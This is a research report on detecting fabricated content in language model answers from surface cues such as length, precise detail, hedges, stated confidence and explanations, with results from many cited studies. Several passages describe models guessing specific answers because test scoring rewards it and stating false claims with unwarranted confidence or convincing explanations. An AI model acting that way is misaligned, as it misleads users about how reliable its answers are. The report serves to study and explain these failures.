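# Detecting fabricated content in language model output from surface cues, and the limits of doing so

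## Fabricated content and the cues used to spot it

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and they answer a question by extending it with likely words. Much of their output is accurate, but the inaccurate parts tend to be written as fluently as the rest. A fabrication is content that a model presents as fact although it is false or has no source, such as a reference to a book or article that does not exist.

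The more common word for fabricated content is "hallucination", but researchers disagree about what it covers. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, apply it to fluent text that is inaccurate or lacks outside support. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would limit it to errors that a model states without any sign of doubt. Only 35% of the recent papers they audited defined it that way. They also cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication". This report uses "fabrication", except when discussing studies that use "hallucination" for the same thing.

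In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on model output without verifying it (cited in Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*). People who don't verify an answer can judge it only by how it looks.

### Why a false answer looks like a true one

Take a birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. All three wrong answers are perfectly good dates, because training text is full of sentences that give birthdays, and from these a model picks up that a day and a month belong in that slot. The pattern does not reveal which day and month belong to one little-documented person.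 (For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved that a model whose probabilities are well calibrated must err at some minimum rate.)

Models invent references in the same way, but with more details to fill in. Kalai's team asked three models for the title of his doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o produced "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods in interactive machine learning, from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one about algorithms for learning and playing games, from MIT in 2007. No model got the title or the year right. Yet every answer has a suitable topic, a real university and a believable date, so a reader from outside the field could not rank the three by accuracy just from reading them.

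Later training does not reliably fix this. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models, most of which give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule guessing can only help, and a guess has to be specific to score, such as "30 September" rather than "some time in autumn". A precise detail is therefore poor evidence that the model had anything to base it on.

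### Four ways of detecting a fabrication

Surface cues are features of a text that a reader can judge without looking anything up, such as its length, its tone or the format of its citations.

Lookup means checking the claim against an outside source. A university library catalogue, for example, would quickly show whether the dissertation exists. But the result depends on the quality of the source. Alansari and Luqman note that outdated or irrelevant documents can lead a checker to miss a fabrication or flag a true statement.

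Repeated sampling involves asking the model the same question several times and comparing the answers. It would have exposed the fabricated birthday, since three different dates cannot all be right. It fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

The remaining method uses the model's internal states, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. This requires access to the numbers, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

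Kim and colleagues compared 14 published methods on two small open models and sorted the models' errors by type. The hardest errors to detect were those that the model stated without hedging and that persisted however the question was reworded. Among the methods that estimate a model's uncertainty, those that read internal states were the best at catching these errors, and those that relied on the model's wording were the worst. Wording-based methods worked best on answers in which the model had already expressed doubt, where a reader has little need for a detector. This report still focuses on surface cues because most people rely on them, and it discusses other methods only to show what the text leaves out.

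### False is not the same as machine-written

Much research on surface cues is about whether a person or a machine wrote a text, rather than whether its content is fabricated. Identifying the writer does not settle whether the content is true, because both people and models produce true and false statements. For example, if a chatbot gives one correct date and one invented one, a perfect authorship detector will correctly label both as machine-written, but this does not help a reader decide which date to trust.

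*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 language models could tell 1,000 human texts from 15,000 machine texts. Models from 2023 and early 2024 averaged 52% accuracy, barely better than a coin flip, while models from 2026 averaged about 94%. These results measure how well the models recognise machine prose and don't directly show whether they could pick out a false sentence.

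Authorship studies are still useful here because they include some of the most careful measurements of how judges use cues. Yuan and colleagues report a result that calls for caution about a judge's stated reasons. Given the same machine-written passage on medical malpractice, DeepSeek-V3 cited its detail and coherence as signs of a human author, while the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited predictable transitions and a uniform tone as signs of a machine.

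### Cue validity and cue use

Distinguishing cue validity from cue use resolves such disagreements. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is associated with what the judge wants to know, and cue use is how strongly the judge relies on that cue. The idea comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who described perception as a lens. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) illustrates it with a tourist in Manhattan estimating the heights of skyscrapers. The tourist cannot see a height in metres, but can count floors or compare neighbouring buildings. Each cue tracks the true height to some degree (its validity) and carries some weight in the estimate (its use). Estimates are good when the weights given to the cues match their validities.

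Psychologists write this as an equation. Leaving aside anything that the measured cues fail to capture, the correlation between judgment and truth is

*achievement* = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ

where *R*ₑ is how well the cues together predict the truth, *R*ₛ is how consistently the judge applies a weighting of them, and *G* is how closely that weighting matches the correct one. A judge can therefore fail because the text holds no good cues, because the judge is erratic, or because the judge steadily weighs the wrong things.

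Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied the equation to language models judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Fifteen cues predicted the truth moderately well (*R*ₑ = 0.56). The matching *G* between the models' answers and the correct weighting ranged from 0.83 down to 0.15, and at 0.15 even a perfectly consistent judge would achieve a correlation of only about 0.08 with the truth. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, every model tested rated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length barely predicted the truth (a correlation of 0.03). The most valid single cue was the rate of first-person pronouns (an absolute correlation of 0.33), but the models' answers did not reflect it. Probes on the same models' internal states separated the two kinds of review well, so the internal states contained information that the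 answers made little use of.

People show the same mismatch. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 participants to judge whether a person or an AI had written self-descriptions of the kind found on Airbnb, a dating site and a freelancing site. In the main experiments, half of the profiles came from real users and half from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on such profiles. Participants were right 50 to 52% of the time. Neither a cash bonus for accuracy nor feedback after each judgment helped.

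Participants' guesses agreed somewhat more often than chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.07, which is small but far beyond what chance would explain in a sample of this size. Agreement without accuracy suggests that participants relied on the same cues and that those cues do not work. To find these cues, the researchers ran two regressions, one predicting what participants believed and the other predicting who had really written the profile. In the table, a number above 1 means that the cue raised the odds of "machine", and one below 1 that it lowered them.

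| Cue in the profile | Odds that readers suspected a machine | Odds that a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | no reliable link |
| Family words | 0.91 | no reliable link |

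Readers correctly treated nonsense and repetition as signs of machine text, though they gave repetition far too little weight. They misjudged whether grammar, rare word pairs, long words and contractions pointed to a human or a machine. The text did contain usable evidence, since a rule that flagged any profile which at least one in three separate raters had called nonsensical or repetitive reached 58.8% accuracy. Readers' mistakes could also be exploited. When Jakesch and colleagues selected machine profiles with features that readers associated with human writing, participants judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that humans had written.

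The models were primitive by present standards, so the specific cues will be out of date. A regression on the cues predicted participants' judgments with only 57.6% accuracy, so a large part of each judgment reflects individual taste or noise. The gap between how informative a cue is and how much people rely on it is the finding that carries over to fabrications.

### Scoring a detector

Accuracy alone leaves out too much information to compare cues fairly. Suppose a detector gives each of ten answers a suspicion score, and four are fabricated (F) and six genuine (G). Ranked from most to least suspicious, the answers are F, F, G, F, G, G, G, F, G, G.

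If the detector flags the top five items, it catches three of the four fabricated ones. Precision, the share of flagged items that are fabricated, is 3/5, or 60%. Recall, the share of fabricated items that the detector flags, is 3/4, or 75%. Flagging only the top two would raise precision to 100% and cut recall to 50%.

AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random fabricated answer as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It does not depend on the cutoff for flagging an answer. Four fabricated and six genuine answers make 24 pairs. The two fabrications at the top each outrank all six genuine answers, the next outranks five, and the last outranks two. The fabricated answer therefore ranks higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

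A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still have very poor recall. In pilot work by Laubrock on machine-written German chat messages, Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, but it labelled at most 16% of the machine messages as machine-written under any prompt. Its ratings tended to rank machine messages above human ones, but its threshold for labelling them was too high. GPT-5.4-mini's AUROC on the same task was between 0.20 and 0.34. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank human messages as more likely to be machine-written than the machine messages, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

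Precision also depends on how common fabrications are. The detector in the example flags three quarters of fabricated answers and a third of genuine ones. If 40 of 1,000 answers were fabricated, it would flag 30 of them along with 320 genuine answers, and precision would drop to about 9% with the AUROC unchanged. Alansari and Luqman report that many detectors based on a model's uncertainty flag too much, and that their precision suffers most where hallucinations are rare.

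### The cues that people and tools report

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. In 46% of the usable comments, students described verifying the answer, mostly by looking it up and otherwise by going back to the same model, for instance by repeating the question. The rest described an impression of the answer itself. The following list combines these impressions with Ryser and colleagues' survey of 192 people and the explanations that Yuan and colleagues collected from models judging authorship.

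- Illogical, inconsistent or unexpected content. Slightly under half of the students' impressions fall here, and 58% of the people in Ryser's survey who had met hallucinations named poor content quality.
- Length and coverage. Nearly a fifth of the students' impressions concern answers that are too long, too detailed, too general or beside the point.
- Missing sources or evidence.
- Manner. Students mention big words for simple matters, repetition, and a model that agrees with everything.
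- Intuition or common sense, which 5% of those with experience of hallucinations reported in Ryser's survey.
- Structure and specificity. Models often cite regular organisation and generic wording as signs of a machine, and specific examples as signs of a human.

Some of these cues conflict, since a student may distrust an answer for having too much detail or too little. People also lack full insight into their own judgments. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI responses, reviews decades of research comparing the weights judges said they gave to cues with estimates of the weights they actually gave. The two matched only partially. Survey respondents can also describe only the fabrications they noticed. In Ryser's survey, 14% were unsure whether they had ever encountered one. One respondent wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being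 affected."

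## Length and amount of detail

Some of the students whom Shoufan and Esmaeil surveyed were wary of answers that seemed too long or too detailed. In experiments, however, readers tend to trust longer answers more, while software that uses length to look for fabrications treats a long answer as a warning sign.

### Readers trust longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate, for each of 40 questions, the probability that a model's answer was right, based only on its explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time.

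In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers reached 0.75 to 0.78. Participants never saw these probabilities, and the explanations evidently did little to convey them.

In the second experiment, 179 participants read explanations in which the model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" and gave a long explanation, a short one, or no reasons at all. The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had 24 to 34. The statement of confidence alone had 9. Each question appeared about equally often in all nine combinations of confidence and length, so length did not indicate whether the answer was right.

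Participants still gave higher estimates after long explanations than after short ones (a Bayes factor of 25), and higher estimates after short explanations than after bare statements (over 100). A Bayes factor is how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. It measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, which the paper shows only in a chart. The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference.

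The comparison with bare statements does not isolate the effect of length, because those statements gave no reasons. Comparing long explanations with short ones is a fairer test, and the evidence there is weaker but still strong. Steyvers and colleagues think that participants read the explanations superficially and took length as a quick sign of quality. Few participants could have checked the content. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and when they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

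The model's stated uncertainty also had a strong effect, with Bayes factors above 100 at every step from "not sure" to "sure". The researchers then simulated a model whose wording reflects its actual confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. AUROC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. They had tuned the matching rule on the same ratings, which inflates the result, but for GPT-3.5 the average over all the rules they tried was still 0.65, compared with 0.59 for default explanations. The wording helped because the researchers had matched it to the model's internal probabilities, which a reader cannot see.

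Results from other experiments differ on how far this extends. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations make people rely more on a model, even when its answer is wrong. But in a user study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not raise people's average confidence in their own decisions, which was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.78 or 5.70 with one, depending on the type.

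Training may make the problem worse. Steyvers and colleagues point out that people prefer longer, more detailed explanations and that developers train models on such preferences, which could teach a model to write more convincingly than its knowledge warrants.

### Length as a detector

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested whether an answer's length is a sign of error. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered about 11,600 questions from three standard sets: NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer against a reference answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the three sets when the prompt included five sample questions and answers.

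| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of those ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how scattered they are. Perplexity uses the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and EigenScore uses the model's internal states. An AUROC of 0.67 means that a wrong answer is longer than a right one about two times in three. That is modest, but length takes almost no computation, and on Mistral it beats perplexity and roughly equals EigenScore. Only the length of the answer itself is a surface cue, since the mean and spread of lengths require sampling ten more answers.

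Some of the more elaborate detectors may be measuring length. EigenScore correlated with length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, and semantic entropy at 0.44 and 0.63. Perplexity correlated positively with length on Llama (0.84) but negatively on Mistral (−0.42).

Such correlations are ambiguous, because wrong answers could be both longer and less certain without one causing the other. *The First Token Knows* (2026) checked for this in a detector based on a model's confidence in the first token (a word or word fragment) of its answer. On the question set PopQA, the detector's correlation with length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models. It shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04 after the researchers adjusted for whether each answer was right, so the detector was not simply measuring length on that set. On TriviaQA, a correlation as strong as −0.18 remained after the adjustment.

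A stricter remedy is to compare only answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) did this for models answering from supplied documents, which lowered the AUROC of length alone to between 0.500 and 0.530. Any success a detector has on those answers must therefore come from something other than length.

### When the marking penalises length

Many earlier studies graded answers with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference answer. It combines precision, the fraction of the answer that matches the reference, with recall, the fraction of the reference that appears in the answer.

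Suppose the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference answer is "1813". A model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of its twelve words matches, so precision is 1/12 and recall is 1. The combined score is

2 × (1/12) × 1 / (1/12 + 1) = 2/13 ≈ 0.15

Researchers commonly count anything below 0.3 as a hallucination, so this correct answer fails for being a full sentence.

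*The Illusion of Progress* demonstrates the flaw in the marking with a repetition test. Duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers made them longer without changing any facts, yet after four repetitions the measured detection AUROC had risen from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open, from 0.842 to 0.948 on SQuAD and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. The test discredits the marking but doesn't show whether false answers really are longer. Length's performance under GPT-4o-mini's marking is better evidence on that question. For Mistral without sample answers in the prompt, length's AUROC dropped from 0.908 to 0.644 under that marking.

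Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why some marking errors matter more than others. Let *p* be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and *q* the share marked incorrect that really are incorrect. If the marking errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, their result simplifies to

*measured AUROC* − 0.5 = (*true AUROC* − 0.5) × (*p* + *q* − 1)

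With *p* and *q* both at 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.70 would score 0.66. Every detector's score shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But if the marking and a detector both depend on length, the marking errors favour that detector and can change the ranking.

Santilli and colleagues saw this across four models and four question sets. Length looked competitive when they marked answers by word overlap, but it came last when a language model marked them. This conflicts with *The Illusion of Progress*, where length did fairly well even when a language model marked the answers. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", whereas the other team asked for an answer "as briefly as possible" and gave examples such as "Paris" and "Cheetah".

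### Refusals and one-word answers

When the right answer is one or two words, almost any response that departs from that format is longer, including a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question." *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, although they contain no fabricated content.

The published counts limit how much this could inflate the result. In the worst case, every refusal is longer than every correct answer. If refusals make up a share *r* of the supposed hallucinations, and *A* is the AUROC for the rest, the measured AUROC is then *r* + (1 − *r*) × *A*. Solving for *A* gives the last column.

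| Model and question set | Refusals as a share of "hallucinations" | AUROC of length | Lowest possible AUROC without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 27% | 0.686 | 0.57 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 27% | 0.687 | 0.57 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 8% | 0.640 | 0.61 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 5% | 0.664 | 0.65 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 7% | 0.685 | 0.66 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 1% | 0.729 | 0.73 |

For Llama on NQ-Open and SQuAD, refusals could account for more than half of length's advantage over chance. They cannot explain the result for Mistral on TriviaQA, where length worked best, because the model refused only 11 of 3,842 questions.

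The demand for very short answers could still explain part of that result. A model may give only the name when it has learned it, and add qualifications or background when it hasn't. Removing the five sample answers from the prompt lowered the average AUROC of length from 0.671 to 0.643 for Llama and from 0.693 to 0.644 for Mistral. These drops are consistent with the cue depending partly on a strict format, although the AUROC rose for Llama on TriviaQA.

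The relationship between length and truth can also reverse from one dataset to another. In TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the true answers are longer than the false ones, so a detector trained on trivia questions to score longer answers as less likely to be true would tend to rank the false answers above the true ones.

### Why long answers contain more errors

An answer of several paragraphs makes many claims. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5% for one claim, about 40% for ten and about 92% for fifty. Length can therefore be a good sign that an answer contains an error, even if the sentences in long answers are as reliable as those in short ones.

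Many evaluations count an answer as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported passage. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) did so in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, using answers based on supplied documents in which annotators had marked unsupported passages. They included length as a baseline to see whether 46 measures of a model's uncertainty added anything to it. Even among fairly short outputs, the hallucinated share can rise with length, though unevenly. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), where three quarters of the outputs had fewer than 174 characters, the share was 45%, 61%, 58% and 70% across four bands of increasing length.

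The type of question can also create a link between length and error. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) asked six systems, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, three kinds of question about 856 chest X-rays, and counted both invented and missed findings as hallucinations. Answers with errors averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without, and length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.782. But requests for a diagnosis produced long answers that nearly always contained an error, while yes-or-no questions produced short answers with far fewer errors. The AUROC was 0.449 for yes-or-no questions alone, slightly worse than chance, and 0.645 for open descriptions.

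For diagnoses it was 0.789, but this figure may largely reflect which system produced the answer. Wang and Li's error rates imply that about two thirds of the error-free diagnoses came from one system, BiomedCLIP, which matches images to a fixed list of findings and averages only 128 characters on this task. The two commercial models both made errors in about 71% of their answers, although GPT-5.1 averaged 1,725 characters and Gemini 3 Flash 1,084.

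In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked individual claims instead of whole answers. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, in 100 to 500 words, and looked up every claim on Wikipedia and, where necessary, Google. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500 in the biographies, and from 98.1% to 96.9% in the other descriptions. Claims in longer answers were slightly less reliable, but the difference is too small to help a reader decide whether to believe a particular claim.

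*The Illusion of Progress* suggests two reasons why false answers are long: a model elaborates to keep a false answer coherent, and one error leads to more. The paper tests neither, but Zhao and colleagues tested the second. They put false details into the opening sentence of each biography, such as changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue. Accuracy in the next sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Accuracy over the whole continuation was 91.2% after the false opening and 90.8% after the original. In biographies without inserted errors, a claim was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect did not last.

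The amount of text already written did not matter either. The accuracy of a 200-word section on a person's career stayed at about 92.5%, whether 100 words or more than 400 came before it. Accuracy fell when the model had to write more about one topic. 86.0% of GPT-4o's claims were supported when it wrote 400 words about either a person's early life or their career, compared with 88.3% when it divided the 400 words between the two. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first, then fills the remaining space with less certain ones.

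This is evidence against errors snowballing in biographies, where most facts don't depend on one another. But in an explanation of a wrong answer, each step has to support the conclusion, so one mistake could well require others. The experiment also doesn't show whether models elaborate to make false answers coherent.

### Precise details

A precise claim can never be more probable than a vaguer claim it implies. For example, "born on 25 October 1949" can be wrong about the day even when the year is right. An exact date or figure could still be a useful sign that a model knows its subject, if the model is precise mainly where it has good information. None of these studies tests this, because they count words, claims and errors without comparing precise claims with vague ones.

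Fabrications need not involve unusual detail. In the five systems whose errors Wang and Li classified fully, invented details made up about 3% of the errors and invented findings nearly half. The findings invented most often were common ones, such as lung opacity and fluid around the lungs.

An invented detail can look just like a real one. Zhao and colleagues compare two of GPT-4o's biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru. The 100-word version lists him as Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010 to October 2011. The 200-word version dates his appointment to 2009, which is false.

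## Confident, hedged and inconsistent wording

A reader who cannot judge an answer by its details can still notice how sure it sounds. This is a reasonable guide between people. Someone who is unsure will often add a hedge, a phrase such as "probably" or "I think" that limits their commitment to a statement, so listeners tend to take plain assertion as a sign of knowledge. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, connect such trust with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people in conversation try to be truthful. They also cite evidence that people find a message more credible when it is easier to process, and language models write very readable prose.

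A model's tone doesn't reliably reflect what it has learned. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that training text shows a model how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. Encyclopedias state birthdays without hedges because editors have usually checked them, and a model that imitates them will state an invented birthday just as plainly. Later training can add to the problem, since training on human approval may reward an assured tone. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models prioritized helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

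*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in models' internal states that tracked whether an answer was right and another that tracked how much confidence the model expressed. The two were nearly at right angles (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction). Using the internal estimate of accuracy to adjust the stated confidence improved calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right, by a factor of four to seven. The models' internal states therefore contained usable information about their errors, much of which was missing from their wording.

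### How often hedges mark errors

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often models hedged without being asked to. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. A hedge is therefore some evidence of an error, but checking only hedged answers would miss about three quarters of the wrong ones. The models' tone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

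Some questions left out information the model needed to answer, such as which person or place they were about. Models that answered anyway were guessing, and 52.0% of these answers were wrong. Yet the models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that chance could explain. The models first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information in only 27 of their 471 answers to the incomplete questions.

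Hedges can be more informative when a model has to separate what is in the text it is given from what it learned in training. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model gave two-part answers, using "as far as I know" for the part based on training. The table shows how often that part was right.

| Wording | Qwen: share of answers | Qwen: accuracy | Llama: share of answers | Llama: accuracy |
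|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 24% | 79.9% | 42% | 70.9% |
| No hedge or confidence word | 67% | 58.7% | 29% | 61.1% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 5% | 41.7% | 20% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 4% | 28.3% | 10% | 30.0% |

Accuracy falls steadily down the table for both models. The counts imply an AUROC of about 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama, which is higher than in *Wrong with Confidence* but still modest. Answers marked "not sure" or "possibly" were the most likely to be wrong, at about 70%, but they accounted for only 7% of Qwen's errors and 17% of Llama's.

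### Asking for a percentage

A user can also ask a model how likely its answer is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Each model answered 200 four-option questions three times and gave a probability with every answer. Some questions were nearly impossible to answer from training text, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

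The researchers scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% will score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average. A model that always states 100% and is right 80% of the time will score 0.20, which is worse, because the measure punishes confident errors heavily.

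Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, although it was among the newest Google models tested. Nearly all its stated probabilities were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation.

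Small models can be much more overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that were right only 16 to 29% of the time on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

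How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy also depends on the language of the question. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On exam questions in African languages, the error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. In English the two errors were about equal. A stated percentage can therefore be a fair guide for one model and language and nearly useless for another, and a reader cannot tell which from the percentage itself.

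### What readers do with hedges

Readers respond to hedges. Steyvers and colleagues saw this with trivia and exam questions, and Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested it with medical questions in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could use any resources. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The system answered four of the eight questions incorrectly.

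One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For two other groups, the researchers hedged a random half of the answers, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The last group saw no AI answers, so its agreement rate shows how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.

| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
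|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that were not statistically significant. One participant in the first-person group wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

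First-person hedges reduced overreliance, which means agreeing with a system when it is wrong, but did not remove it. On questions the system got wrong, participants without AI were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for those who saw plain answers and 52.0% when the wrong answer carried a first-person hedge. Some of the improvement may have come from internet searches, which participants in the first-person hedge group reported making for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones.

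Because the researchers placed the hedges at random, they gave no clue to which answers were wrong. They could still help because the system was wrong half the time, which made general caution useful. In the first-person group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the system was right. At those rates, random hedges would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the gain was 15.2 points and the loss 11.7, which puts the break-even point at about 57%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why hedges in a more accurate system need to appear more often on answers that are likely to be wrong.

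Hedging also has a drawback for developers, because participants who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for plain answers). In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested other ways of handling doubtful details with 148 people. Removing the details or making them vaguer produced more trust than highlighting them. Replacing an exact date with "in the 1950s" makes an error less likely, but the reader may no longer see that the date was in doubt.

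### Explanations and contradictions

Contradictions can also be a sign that an answer is unreliable. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, which shares some authors with Kim and colleagues' paper, first reports a think-aloud study in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT. Participants took contradictions within or between responses as a sign of unreliability. Otherwise they were easily misled. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Their average confidence in those nine was 6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.97 when they agreed with a right answer.

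The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Theta was right half the time. Each response included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

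| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, participants agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Compared with that row, explanations raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. They also made a false answer seem as well supported as a true one. Without sources, participants rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

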